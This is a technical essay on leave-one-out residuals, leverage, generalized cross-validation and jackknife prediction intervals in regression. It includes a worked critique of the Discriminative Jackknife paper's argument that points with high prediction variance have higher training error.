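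Stability does not change this. The ten-nearest-neighbours method is stable for every distribution, and its jackknife intervals have finite length, so they must fail at some inputs for some distributions. Suppose that 95 per cent of inputs lie in a region where the label is always 0, and that elsewhere the label is 1 or −1 with equal probability. With 10,000 training points, over 90 per cent of the leave-one-out residuals are 0, so the jackknife interval has zero width. It covers about 95 per cent of new labels overall. In the noisy region, it covers a label only if all ten neighbours have the same label as the new point, which happens about once in a thousand cases.

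## Variance and error at a single point in linear regression

Average risk and average coverage do not show which points have large errors. In least-squares linear regression, a short calculation gives the expected error at every training point, both when the model has trained on that point and when it has not.

### Leverage

Least squares chooses the p weights of a linear model (counting the intercept, if there is one) to minimise the sum of squared training residuals. Suppose that n exceeds p and that no input variable is redundant. The prediction at each training input is then a weighted sum of all the training labels:

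$$f(x_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} H_{ij}\,y_j, \qquad H = X(X^TX)^{-1}X^T,$$

where row i of the matrix X is the input $x_i$. The entries of H depend only on the inputs. The leverage of point i is the diagonal entry $h_i = H_{ii}$, the weight of the point's own label in its own prediction. If $y_i$ rises by 1 and nothing else changes, $f(x_i)$ rises by $h_i$.

When the model is just the mean of four numbers, every leverage is one quarter. In general, leverages lie between 0 and 1 and add up to p, so their average is p/n. Monari and Dreyfus, in *Withdrawing an example from the training set*, interpret this sum as a budget: a point with leverage close to 1 uses up almost one whole parameter, and a point with leverage close to 0 uses almost none. For a straight line with an intercept,

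$$h_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_i - \bar x)^2}{\sum_j (x_j - \bar x)^2},$$

so the points with high leverage are those whose inputs lie far from the average input $\bar x$.

### The leave-one-out identity

For least squares, one fit is enough to find all n leave-one-out residuals:

$$y_i - f_{-i}(x_i) = \frac{y_i - f(x_i)}{1 - h_i}.$$

Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, obtain this from a formula for updating the inverse of a matrix. It also follows from a change of one label:

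1. Replace $y_i$ by $f_{-i}(x_i)$, the prediction of the model trained without point i, and keep all the other labels.
2. The model $f_{-i}$ has no error at the altered point, and it already has the smallest possible sum of squares on the other n − 1. Least squares on the altered data therefore returns $f_{-i}$.
3. The original and altered data differ only in label i, which has weight $h_i$ in the prediction at $x_i$. Hence $f(x_i) - f_{-i}(x_i) = h_i\,(y_i - f_{-i}(x_i))$.
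4. Subtracting both sides from $y_i - f_{-i}(x_i)$ gives $y_i - f(x_i) = (1 - h_i)(y_i - f_{-i}(x_i))$, which is the identity.

When the leverage is one quarter, the factor is 4/3, as in the table for 0, 3, 6 and 15. Step 3 also shows that in-sample stability depends on leverage, since removing a point changes the prediction at that point by $h_i$ times its leave-one-out residual.

### Variance and error at the same point

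Now suppose that the linear model is correct and that each label has independent noise with mean zero and the same variance s. Keep the inputs fixed and imagine drawing the labels again and again. The variance of the prediction at $x_i$ is

$$s\sum_j H_{ij}^2 = s\,h_i.$$

The sum equals $h_i$ because $H$ is symmetric and $H^2 = H$. The second property holds because a least-squares fit to the first fit's predictions leaves them unchanged.

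In the training residual, the point's own noise has weight $1 - h_i$, and the noise at each other point j has weight $-H_{ij}$. The expected squared training residual is therefore

$$s\,[(1 - h_i)^2 + h_i - h_i^2] = s\,(1 - h_i).$$

Dividing by $(1 - h_i)^2$, as the identity requires, gives an expected squared leave-one-out residual of $s/(1 - h_i)$.

The prediction variance and the expected squared training residual add up to s at every point. So where the prediction varies more, the training error is lower by the same amount, while the leave-one-out error is higher. This pattern is the reverse of the one claimed for deep learning.

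The prediction variance also determines how much the training error underestimates the error on new labels. For a fresh label at $x_i$, the full model's expected squared error is $s(1 + h_i)$, the sum of the label's noise variance and the prediction variance. This exceeds the expected squared training residual by $2sh_i$, twice the prediction variance. Averaged over the training points, the excess is $2sp/n$, which is Efron's optimism for least squares.

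The leave-one-out error is higher still, because the model trained without point i has less information there. Its prediction variance at $x_i$ is $s\,h_i/(1 - h_i)$ instead of $s\,h_i$. Monari and Dreyfus note that as the leverage $h_i$ approaches 1, the model learns the point almost perfectly, but the confidence interval for the prediction there grows without bound if the point is left out.

### Five points on a line

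We fit a straight line to data with inputs 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10. The average input is 3.2, and the squared distances from it add up to 62.8, so the leverage at 10 is 1/5 + 6.8²/62.8 = 0.936. All errors in the table are expected squared errors in units of s.

| Input | Leverage (= prediction variance) | Training residual | Fresh label, full model | Leave-one-out residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.363 | 0.637 | 1.36 | 1.57 |
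| 1 | 0.277 | 0.723 | 1.28 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 0.223 | 0.777 | 1.22 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 0.201 | 0.799 | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 1.94 | 15.7 |

The training residuals order the points in reverse of their error on fresh labels. The residuals are smallest at 10, where the model's prediction varies most and that error is largest.

Suppose the inputs 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 have labels 0, 1, 2, 3 and 20. A least-squares line fitted to the first four points predicts 10 at input 10, an error of 10. A line fitted to all five predicts 19.36 at that input, which leaves a training residual of 0.64. The largest training residual, of size 1.78, is at input 3, whose label is in line with the other three, so someone who used the largest residual to find a bad label would pick the wrong point.

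Extra noise in the label at 10 would not correct the ranking, because that label has a weight of 0.064 in its own training residual and 0.178 in the residual at 3. The noise would therefore add more to the training error at 3 than at 10.

However, unequal noise can reverse the pattern in other designs. Suppose a model predicts the mean of each of two groups of ten patients, with noise variance 1 in the first group and 4 in the second. Every patient has a leverage of 0.1. The prediction variances are 0.1 and 0.4, and the expected squared training residuals are 0.9 and 3.6, so both are higher in the noisier group.

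A wrong model can have a similar effect. If the true relationship is not linear, the average prediction at $x_i$ differs from the true mean label by some $b_i$. In Rosset and Tibshirani's decomposition, this adds $b_i^2$ to the expected squared training residual and $b_i^2/(1 - h_i)^2$ to the expected squared leave-one-out residual. Training error can therefore be high at a high-leverage point if the model fits badly there, but the leave-one-out error will be much higher.

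### Coverage when p is half of n

A single extreme input caused the problem in the five-point example, but with many input variables, every point can have high leverage. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian, the noise is normal, and there are half as many weights as training points. In a large sample, all leverages are then close to 1/2, so the training risk is about 0.5s and the leave-one-out risk is about 2s.

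The leave-one-out figure is the accurate one. Rosset and Tibshirani give an exact formula for Gaussian inputs and a correct model, by which the expected true risk is

$$s\,\frac{n-1}{n-p-1}.$$

With n = 100 and p = 50 this is 2.02s.

These two risks determine the coverage of the naive interval. The training residuals have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{0.5s}$, so the 90 per cent quantile of their sizes is $1.645\sqrt{0.5s}$, or $1.16\sqrt{s}$. Errors at new points have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2s}$. The interval therefore extends only 0.82 of these larger standard deviations either side of the prediction, which covers a normally distributed error about 59 per cent of the time. For other values of p/n below 1, the interval extends 1.645(1 − p/n) standard deviations of the error at a new point each way.

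| p/n | Training risk | Leave-one-out risk | Coverage of a nominal 90% naive interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99s | 1.01s | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.90s | 1.11s | 86% |
| 0.5 | 0.50s | 2.0s | 59% |
| 0.9 | 0.10s | 10s | 13% |

The jackknife interval is twice as wide as the naive one at p/n = 0.5, and it covers about 90 per cent of new labels, as Steinberger and Leeb's result for least squares implies. The jackknife relies on out-of-sample stability, so it works here even though the training risk and the leave-one-out risk stay far apart however large n is.

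The right way to rescale training residuals depends on what they are meant to represent. *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension? (2016)* explains that no simple rescaling will in general recover the distribution of the noise when p is a sizeable fraction of n. With a leverage of 1/2, half of the variance of a training residual comes from the noise in other labels. Even if the noise took only the values 1 and −1, the training residuals would spread over a range of values. The distribution needed for a prediction interval is easier to recover, because errors at new points contain a similar mixture, with half of their variance coming from noise in the new label and half from error in the fitted model. Dividing each training residual by $1 - h_i$ therefore gives the right spread for the interval.

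### Generalized cross-validation

If all leverages are equal, the identity has the same factor at every point, and the leave-one-out risk is a fixed multiple of the training risk. Generalized cross-validation (GCV) applies this factor even when the leverages differ, by replacing each one with their average:

$$\text{GCV} = \frac{R_{\text{train}}}{(1 - \bar h)^2}, \qquad \bar h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i.$$

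For least squares, $\bar h = p/n$. With half as many weights as data points, the factor is 4, and multiplying the training risk of 0.5s by it gives the correct value of 2s. We can therefore estimate leave-one-out risk well from training risk, even when the two are far apart, if we know their ratio.

In *Smoothing Noisy Data with Spline Functions* (1979), Craven and Wahba used GCV to decide how smooth a fitted curve should be. In *Generalized Cross-Validation as a Method for Choosing a Good Ridge Parameter* (1979), Golub, Heath and Wahba used it to choose the penalty in ridge regression. They wanted a criterion that does not change when the data are rotated, because ordinary leave-one-out can fail in some coordinates. In their extreme case, each label depends on its own weight, and the other labels carry no information about that weight. The leave-one-out prediction is then zero for every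 penalty, so the leave-one-out risk cannot be used to choose one. They therefore rotated the data to make all the leverages equal and applied leave-one-out to the rotated data, which gives GCV.

Golub and colleagues also show that GCV is a weighted leave-one-out risk. The squared leave-one-out residual at point i has weight $(1 - h_i)^2/(1 - \bar h)^2$, so points with high leverage count for less. In the five-point example, the point at 10 has a weight of only 0.011. GCV averages 1.67s, while the leave-one-out risk averages 4.24s. Almost three quarters of that 4.24s comes from the point at 10. With a correct model and equal noise, the average of GCV is never above that of the leave-one-out risk, and the two are equal only if all leverages are equal.

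Which of them is the better guide depends on where the new inputs will fall. For fresh labels at the same five inputs, the true figure is 1.4s, and GCV is much closer. If the distribution of new inputs often produces values far from the rest, GCV can be too low.

GCV also magnifies the random error in the training risk. With n = 100, p = 50 and normal noise, the training risk has a mean of 0.5s and a standard deviation of 0.1s, so GCV has a mean of 2s and a standard deviation of 0.4s. Rosset and Tibshirani compare GCV with an estimate that adds a fixed correction to the training risk, which requires knowing s. At p/n = 0.5, the variance of GCV is about 16 times that of this estimate. They point out that if the model is wrong, using GCV amounts to assuming that the misfit at new inputs is $1/(1 - p/n)^2$ times the misfit at the training inputs. They see no reason for this to hold in general,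 though a close relative of GCV did reasonably well in their simulations with a wrong model.

GCV divides every training residual by the same factor, so it corrects the average error but not the ranking of the points. In the five-point example, the factor is 0.6, and the point at 10 still has the smallest expected residual after the division. To correct the ranking, we need each point's own leverage.

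### Interpolation

Once p reaches n, the model can usually fit every label exactly. The prediction at each training point is then that point's own label, so every leverage is 1 and every training residual is 0. The identity and GCV both become 0/0. The prediction variance is s at every training point, so neither the variance nor the training error distinguishes one point from another.

Ridge regression provides a way round this. The identity still holds for a ridge fit if the penalty keeps the same total weight when a point leaves, because the argument with the altered label works as before. The leverages are now the diagonal entries of $S_\lambda = X(X^TX + n\lambda I)^{-1}X^T$. Write $K = XX^T$ for the matrix of inner products between training inputs, and y for the list of labels. Some algebra gives

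$$I - S_\lambda = n\lambda\,(K + n\lambda I)^{-1}.$$

The training residuals are the entries of $(I - S_\lambda)y$, so each of them contains the factor nλ, and so does each $1 - h_i$. The factor cancels when we divide one by the other. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) uses this to let λ shrink to zero, which leaves

$$y_i - f_{-i}(x_i) = \frac{[K^{-1}y]_i}{[K^{-1}]_{ii}}.$$

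This is the leave-one-out residual of the minimum-norm fit, the interpolating model with the smallest sum of squared weights. The formula requires K to be invertible.

A case with two points is easy to check by hand. Let the inputs be (1, 0) and (1, 1), the labels 1 and 3, and let there be no intercept. Then

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K^{-1}y = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

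The leave-one-out residuals are −1/2 and 2, and refitting without each point in turn gives the same values. Without the first point, the smallest weights that fit the second are (1.5, 1.5), which predict 1.5 at the first input, where the label is 1. Without the second point, the weights are (1, 0), which predict 1 at the second input, where the label is 3. Both training residuals of the full model are zero.

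The same limit gives a value for GCV at zero penalty:

$$\text{GCV}(0) = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\,y^TK^{-2}y}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\operatorname{tr}K^{-1}\right)^2},$$

where the trace tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Shinkyu (2026), in *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression*, proves that GCV defined in this way converges to the true risk, uniformly over a range of penalties that includes zero and some negative values. Negative penalties are worth including because they sometimes give the lowest risk when p exceeds n. The theorem requires p/n to tend to a limit other than 1 and the true relationship to become almost linear as the sample grows.

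In this limit GCV no longer corrects the training risk. The training risk is zero whatever the labels are, so no factor applied to it could recover the leave-one-out risk. The formulas work because they use the labels and inputs directly.

The leave-one-out residuals of an interpolating model also depend on which interpolating model the algorithm selects. Rangamani, Rosasco and Poggio (2020), in *For interpolating kernel machines, minimizing the norm of the ERM solution*, bound the expected squared leave-one-out residual. The bound is smallest for the minimum-norm fit, where it grows with the condition number of K, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. With random inputs, this ratio is very large when p is close to n, and the jackknife also failed there in the simulations of Barber and colleagues.

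### Stopping gradient descent early

The identity assumes the model is an exact minimiser. If gradient descent stops before it reaches the minimum, the second step of the proof fails. The altered label equals the final prediction of $f_{-i}$, but not its predictions earlier in training, so the altered point still affects the weight updates.

The predictions of early-stopped gradient descent on a least-squares problem are still weighted sums of the labels, so generalized cross-validation (GCV) is easy to compute. But Patil, Wu and Tibshirani (2024) proved in *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent* that, as n and p grow in proportion, GCV fails to converge to the true risk at almost every stopping time, even when the linear model is correct and the inputs are independent Gaussians.

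GCV fails worst when p exceeds n. Gradient descent shrinks the residuals at a different exponential rate along each eigenvector of K. Late in training, the slowest direction dominates both the training risk and the correction factor, and GCV approaches n times the squared component of the labels in that direction. That value grows with n, while the true risk stays bounded. In an experiment with 3,000 points and 6,000 input variables, GCV moved far from the true risk as training went on, but the leave-one-out risk stayed accurate throughout.

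Patil and colleagues proved that the leave-one-out risk converges to the true risk at all stopping times at once, without assuming that the true relationship is linear. They also found an exact shortcut for this case that takes less computation than n separate training runs. From the individual leave-one-out residuals, they built prediction intervals whose coverage for the given training set converges to the target.

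## The argument that high-variance points have higher training error

In least squares with equal noise, training error is lowest where the prediction varies most. *Discriminative Jackknife* (Alaa and van der Schaar, 2020) argues that stable models show the opposite pattern, with higher training error at inputs where dropping one training example shifts the prediction more. The paper's goal was to produce prediction intervals for neural networks that are wider where the network is less accurate, and this claim was its reason for expecting the intervals to do so.

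### Coverage and discrimination

Alaa and van der Schaar set two aims for a prediction interval. One is coverage of 1 − α, averaged over training sets and test points. They call the other discrimination. Write W(x) for the width of the interval at input x. For any two inputs x and x′, discrimination requires

$$\mathbb{E}[W(x)] \ge \mathbb{E}[W(x')] \iff \mathbb{E}[\ell(y, f(x))] \ge \mathbb{E}[\ell(y', f(x'))],$$

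where the expectations average over training sets and over the labels at the two inputs. This is a strict condition. The widths have to put all inputs in the same order as the expected losses do, and two inputs with equal widths must have equal expected losses. The jackknife interval has the same width everywhere, so it fails unless the model is equally accurate everywhere.

Their interval combines the leave-one-out residuals, of size $r_i$, with the shifts

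$$v_i(x) = f(x) - f_{-i}(x),$$

the amount by which training point i moves the prediction at x. Its ends are quantiles of the values $f(x) - v_i(x) \pm r_i$. But $f(x) - v_i(x)$ is just $f_{-i}(x)$, so with exact refits this is the jackknife+ interval of Barber and colleagues, with the same guarantee of 1 − 2α.

The new contribution is a way to avoid the n refits. An influence function is the rate at which a model's trained parameters change as one example's weight in the training loss increases. Removing an example amounts to lowering its weight in the average loss by 1/n, so a Taylor series in 1/n can estimate the parameters of each leave-one-out model from the full model alone. The first-order term needs the gradient of the loss at the example and the inverse of H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Later terms reuse that inverse. (The printed algorithm subtracts the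 second-order term, which should be added.) The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of examples, parameters and terms, which in the authors' view limits the method to fairly small networks.

The coverage theorem is for a Taylor series with infinitely many terms, while the experiments used one or two. It also assumes only that every term exists, which is not quite enough, since a Taylor series can diverge or converge to the wrong value.

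### Equation 25 and the six premises

An appendix contains the argument for discrimination. It depends on equation 25, which Alaa and van der Schaar attribute to Devroye and Wagner and apply to models that are stable in the sense of Bousquet and Elisseeff. As n grows,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[|\ell(y, f(x)) - \ell_n(y, f(x))|^2\big] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[|\ell(y, f(x)) - \ell(y, f_{-i}(x))|^2\big] + \text{Const.}$$

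Here $\ell_n$ is the training risk, and the expectation is over the label y at a given x. To get from this equation to discrimination takes six premises, some of which they leave unstated:

1. The interval is wider at inputs where the quantiles of the shifts $v_i(x)$ are larger, because the quantile of the residuals $r_i$ is the same at every input.
2. Those quantiles are larger where the expected shift $\mathbb{E}[v_i(x)]$ is larger.
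3. Equation 25 holds at each individual x.
4. A larger shift in the prediction at x means a larger change in the loss at x.
5. A larger change in the loss at x means a higher training risk at x.
6. A higher training risk at x means a higher expected loss on new labels at x.

The third, fourth and fifth premises together give the claim about training error. None of the six holds in general.

### Interval width and shifts

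To support the link between width and shifts, Alaa and van der Schaar state that an interval's width is at most the sum of twice the quantile of the residuals and the absolute values of the upper and lower quantiles of the shifts. This bound doesn't determine which of two intervals is wider, because the one with the larger bound can still be narrower.

For example, take two inputs at which a model predicts 6, with leave-one-out residuals of size 8, 4, 0 and 12, the same as for the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 15. At the first input the shifts are −2, −1, 0 and 3, and the 80 per cent interval runs from −9 to 16. At the second, the prediction changes only when the third training point is removed, and it then drops from 6 to −3. The shifts are therefore 0, 0, 9 and 0, and the interval runs from −6 to 18. The shift quantiles in the bound add up to 5 at the first input and 9 at the second, but the first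 interval is slightly wider, with a width of 25 compared with 24.

The bound can fail, because the quantile of a sum can exceed the sum of the quantiles. Suppose that, of 99 training points, 9 have a residual of size 1 and no shift, 9 have a shift of −1 and no residual, and 81 have neither. At a 90 per cent target, the quantiles of the residuals and of the shifts are all 0, so the bound gives a width of 0. But 18 of the upper values are 1 above the prediction, and the interval has width 1.

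Replacing the quantiles with expected shifts causes a different problem, because positive and negative shifts can cancel. If a linear model is correct, f(x) and $f_{-i}(x)$ both average to the true mean label at x, so the expected shift is zero at every input, however much the predictions vary. The premise would then imply that the model is equally accurate everywhere. The authors presumably meant the size of the shift, and the rest of the argument makes more sense that way.

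The argument assumes stability, which also keeps the widths from differing much. If removing a training point never moves any prediction by more than τ, each end of the interval lies within τ of the corresponding end of the jackknife interval, whose width is constant. The widths at any two inputs therefore differ by at most 4τ. In the ridge example with labels between 0 and 1 and 10,000 training points, τ is about 0.0042, so the widths differ by less than 0.017.

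### From a bound on average risk to an equation at one input

Devroye and Wagner's inequality gives an upper bound on an average over many points, so it does not apply to an individual x. It uses the change in loss at the removed training point, whereas equation 25 uses the change at x, which need not be in the training set. Equation 25 also replaces the upper bound with an approximate equality, although the bound is not tight. Bousquet and Elisseeff point out that its constants are worse than those of their own bound.

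A rule that always predicts 0 shows that equation 25 can be false. Suppose the label is 0 at nine tenths of inputs and is 1 or −1, with equal probability, at the rest. Under squared loss the training risk is about 0.1, so the left-hand side of the equation is about (0 − 0.1)² = 0.01 at the inputs labelled 0 and (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 at the others. The rule ignores its training data, so it is perfectly stable and the change in loss on the right-hand side is zero everywhere. No single constant can equal both 0.01 and 0.81. If the constant may differ from one input to another, the equation can't be used to compare inputs.

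It's also unclear what the training risk "at x" means. Alaa and van der Schaar define $\ell_n$ as the risk on the whole training sample, which is a single number, but their conclusion compares its value at two different inputs. The only natural meaning is the loss at a training point, so x is a training point in the rest of this discussion.

### From shifts to training error

How much a shift in the prediction changes the loss depends on how wrong the prediction already was. Under squared loss, if the error y − f(x) is e and removing a point lowers the prediction by v, the loss changes by

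$$(e + v)^2 - e^2 = 2ev + v^2.$$

A shift of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.21 when the error is 1. When the error is 0, a shift twice as large raises it by only 0.04, less than a fifth as much.

The most important mistake is in the next step, where Alaa and van der Schaar read equation 25 as showing that a higher leave-one-out risk goes with a higher training risk. Both sides of the equation contain differences between losses, and a difference does not determine either loss. Suppose the loss on new labels is 1 at two training points, and the training loss is 0.9 at one and 0.5 at the other. The gaps are then 0.1 and 0.5. Training loss is usually below the loss on new labels, so for a given loss on new labels, a larger gap means a lower training loss.

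In least squares with equal noise variance s, the gap at a point with leverage h is 2sh and the expected squared training residual is s(1 − h). As leverage increases, the gap therefore grows and the expected squared residual shrinks.

Uniform stability β does support a weaker claim. If the leave-one-out loss at point i exceeds that at point j by more than 2β, the training loss must also be higher at i. A stable model therefore has higher training loss at points where its leave-one-out loss is much higher, for example because those points are much noisier.

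However, this guarantee does not apply to differences that come from prediction variance. In least squares with equal noise, removing point i raises its expected loss by $s h_i(2 - h_i)/(1 - h_i)$, so β must be at least that large. Prediction variance contributes only $s h_i/(1 - h_i)$ to the leave-one-out loss at i. This is always smaller than β, so prediction variance can never create a difference of more than 2β.

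### From training error to test error

The conclusion of the argument in the appendix is about training risk, but discrimination concerns the loss on new labels. The argument needs a further premise to connect the two, and that premise fails in the five-point example, where the training residuals rank the points in the reverse order of their errors on new labels.

Alaa and van der Schaar infer from high prediction variance that training error is high, and would then have to infer from high training error that test error is high. Both inferences are wrong in this example, where the noise is equal and the linear model is correct, because points with higher prediction variance have lower training error, and points with lower training error have higher test error. The two mistakes cancel, so the conclusion that test error rises with prediction variance is true here.

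### Two groups with unequal noise

The conclusion can also fail when the noise differs between inputs. Suppose a model predicts the mean of each of two groups. One group has 10,000 training points with noise variance 1, and the other has 10 points with noise variance 0.01, perhaps because a more precise instrument measured them.

| | Large group | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| Training points | 10,000 | 10 |
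| Noise variance | 1 | 0.01 |
| Prediction variance | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Expected squared training residual | 0.9999 | 0.009 |
| Expected squared error on a new label | 1.0001 | 0.011 |

The small group has ten times the large group's prediction variance, but its training and test errors are each about a hundredth of the large group's. Ranking points from lowest to highest prediction variance would put the accurate predictions last. The model is correct, so misfit does not explain this.

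The interval does not separate the groups either, because it is about 3.3 wide in both. Nearly all leave-one-out residuals come from the large group, so with normal noise and a 90 per cent target their quantile is about 1.64, and the shifts are tiny by comparison. The interval covers about 90 per cent of new labels in the large group. In the small group it extends more than 15 standard deviations of the error in each direction.

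No proof can derive discrimination from stability alone. Suppose that labels and widths are bounded, that inputs vary continuously, and that some method gives a wider interval on average at x than at x′. We can change the labels in a tiny region around x′ so that the model's predictions there are badly wrong. If the region is small enough, training sets almost never contain a point from it, so the average widths hardly change. The interval is still wider on average at x, but the expected loss is now higher at x′. Uniform stability does not depend on the distribution, so an algorithm that has it before the change still has it afterwards. The construction does not apply to a method with the same average width everywhere, but such a method fails to discriminate on any distribution where accuracy varies. Similar reasoning rules out useful intervals with guaranteed coverage at every input.

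### Where prediction variance does indicate error

What survives of the claim follows from a standard decomposition of the expected squared error on a new label at x:

$$\mathbb{E}[(y - f(x))^2] = \text{noise variance at } x + (\text{bias at } x)^2 + \text{prediction variance at } x.$$

If the noise is equal everywhere and the model is correct, the first term is constant and the second is zero, so test error rises one for one with prediction variance. This argument does not use stability, equation 25 or training error.

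How useful this is depends on the size of the third term. In a linear model with 10 weights and 10,000 training points, the average leverage is 0.001, so prediction variance typically adds 0.1 per cent to the noise variance. A 1 per cent difference in noise variance between two inputs will usually outweigh that addition. Prediction variance is more informative at inputs far from the rest of the training data, such as the isolated input 10 in the five-point example.

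The classical jackknife estimates prediction variance from the shifts $v_i(x)$. It adds up their squared deviations from their average and multiplies the sum by (n − 1)/n. For the mean of 0, 3, 6 and 15, the shifts are −2, −1, 0 and 3, the squares add up to 14, and the estimate is 10.5. This equals the usual estimate, the sample variance of 42 divided by 4. But the interval uses quantiles of the individual shifts, which are on a different scale from their combined effect. When a model predicts the mean of 10,000 numbers with variance 1, a single shift is typically about 0.0001, while the standard deviation of the prediction is 0.01.

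### Leave-one-out shift as variance times error

Nickl, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *The Memory Perturbation Equation*, relate prediction variance and training error in a different way. For linear regression, with or without a ridge penalty, they give the exact formula

$$f_{-i}(x_i) - f(x_i) = V_i\,e_i, \qquad e_i = f(x_i) - y_i,$$

where $V_i$ is the variance of the prediction at $x_i$ by the model without point i, in units of the noise variance. (With a penalty, this is a Bayesian variance.) Without a penalty $V_i$ equals $h_i/(1 - h_i)$, and the formula is another way of writing the leave-one-out identity. When the mean of 0, 3, 6 and 15 predicts the number 15, the leverage is 1/4, the variance is 1/3 and the error is 6 − 15 = −9. The shift is therefore −3, which takes the prediction from 6 to 3.

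The memory-perturbation equation is more general. Bayesian learning produces a probability distribution over a model's parameters. Removing an example means dividing this distribution by the example's likelihood, which for many standard distributions only requires subtracting one term per example. Nickl and colleagues treat ordinary training algorithms as approximate Bayesian updates, so they can apply the same subtraction to them. In effect, they take one training step for the removed example in the opposite direction.

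For a neural network, if the distribution is approximately normal, this gives

$$f_{-i}(x_i) - f(x_i) \approx V_i\,e_i, \qquad V_i = \nabla f(x_i)^T H^{-1} \nabla f(x_i),$$

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters and H is now the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. In classification, f is the output before its conversion to a probability, and $e_i$ is the predicted probability minus the label.

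A shift can therefore be large because the variance, the error, or both are large. This gives no reason to expect high-variance points to have large errors. In the five-point example with labels 0, 1, 2, 3 and 20, the point at input 10 has a training residual of 0.64, but its variance of 14.7 makes its shift 9.36. The point at input 3 has the largest residual, 1.78, but its variance is 0.25, so its shift is 0.45.

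For the same reason, a small shift does not imply a small variance. If a classifier assigns a probability of 0.99 to a training image's correct label, the error has size 0.01, and even a variance of 10 shifts the output by only 0.1.

Nickl and colleagues compared estimated shifts in predicted probabilities with those from actual retraining on three image datasets, using a different network for each. The estimates ranked the examples in roughly the same order as retraining did. Most examples had almost no effect when removed, and the few with a larger effect included images that looked ambiguous or mislabelled. They also added each estimated shift to the network's output to estimate leave-one-out loss. This estimate matched the test loss almost perfectly as they varied the strength of the penalty on large weights. During training with stochastic gradient descent, the match depended on how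 they approximated H and worsened when the network overfitted.

### The experiments with the discriminative jackknife

Alaa and van der Schaar first tested their intervals by fitting a network with 100 hidden units to simulated data with one input, where the label was x³ plus noise. The interval had nearly the same width everywhere when the inputs were spread evenly, but when they followed a normal distribution, it was narrowest around 0, where most of the training data lay, and widened towards the extremes. Within each simulation, the noise variance was the same at every input, which is the setting where prediction variance does indicate error.

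With first-order terms alone, the width was constant, and the widening appeared only when they included second-order terms. This is surprising, because the first-order shift already depends on x, and for a stable model the second-order correction should be smaller by a factor of about n. The changes in width might therefore come from the approximation and disappear if the networks were retrained without each point. The problem is small enough to check this by retraining, but the authors do not report doing so. They say that second-order terms were enough to estimate the retrained parameters accurately, but give no figures.

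They then used four standard regression datasets: yacht hydrodynamics, Boston housing, energy efficiency and a fourth that they call naval propulsion in the text and Kin8nm in the results table. They trained on 80 per cent of each dataset, tested on the rest and set a target coverage of 90 per cent. They measured discrimination by how well interval width picked out the tenth of test predictions with the largest errors, using the area under the precision-recall curve as the score. The score is 1 if the widest intervals belong to exactly those predictions, and about 0.1 if the ranking is random.

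They used four comparison methods. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units at prediction time. Probabilistic backpropagation and a sampled Bayesian network both approximate Bayesian learning. The fourth method is an ensemble of five separately trained networks. Each cell gives the ranking score, then the coverage.

| Method | Yacht | Housing | Energy | Kin8nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative jackknife | 0.87, 95.9% | 0.80, 99.8% | 0.77, 98.1% | 0.88, 93.8% |
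| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.67, 100% | 0.86, 99.6% | 0.84, 100% | 0.83, 100% |
| Probabilistic backpropagation | 0.66, 70.4% | 0.85, 5.0% | 0.84, 10.1% | 0.82, 89.9% |
| Ensemble | 0.87, 0% | 0.62, 19.4% | 0.80, 23.6% | 0.82, 21.8% |
| Sampled Bayesian network | 0.81, 82.3% | 0.88, 89.0% | no better than chance | 0.89, 100% |

The discriminative jackknife and dropout both reached the target coverage on all four datasets. Coverage of 99.8 per cent against a target of 90 means the intervals were wider than necessary, but Alaa and van der Schaar do not report widths for these datasets. The ensemble's very low coverage is less surprising given that they based its intervals on the variance of the five networks' predictions and added nothing for label noise.

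The discriminative jackknife's ranking score tied for best on one dataset, came second on another, was fourth of five on Housing, and was the lowest reported on Energy. So its interval widths carried information about errors, but no more consistently than those of the other methods.

Each method made its own predictions, so the errors to be ranked differed between methods. On the yacht data, for instance, the mean squared error was 26.6 for the network used with the discriminative jackknife and 150.9 for dropout. The yacht dataset also has only 308 cases, which leaves about 62 for testing and only about six large errors to detect from the widths.

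These scores concern test error, so even perfect scores would not support the claim about training error. The paper contains no experiment that tests that claim. Such an experiment would have to retrain a network on many training sets, measure the variance of its prediction at each training point and compare that variance with the training loss there.

### Later uses

The stability argument appears to have drawn no direct reply, and later work has mostly dealt with approximating leave-one-out models. Alaa and van der Schaar's companion paper, *Frequentist Uncertainty in Recurrent Neural Networks via Blockwise Influence Functions* (2020), extended the method to networks that process sequences. They leave out whole sequences or blocks of consecutive time steps, because neighbouring observations depend on each other. Their theorem again gives coverage of at least 1 − 2α, this time for exact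 retraining and blocks long enough to contain the dependence, and its proof concerns only coverage.

They also explain the varying widths differently in the companion paper. There, they expect predictions to vary more for sequences that are rare in the training data, which is plausible and does not involve training error. In one simulation, the intervals widened as the noise grew over time. This worked because they compute a separate quantile of the residuals for each time step, and the residuals reflect the unequal noise.

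On intensive-care records from 5,833 patients, the companion method predicted the next day's white blood cell count with 94.4 per cent coverage, against a target of 90. A network trained to predict quantiles reached 83.6 per cent and dropout 49.2 per cent, with much shorter intervals. When the ends of the intervals were used to flag abnormal counts, the companion method's precision was 67 per cent for low counts and 48 per cent for high ones. Dropout achieved 66 and 50 per cent, so the better coverage did little to help identify the patients at risk.

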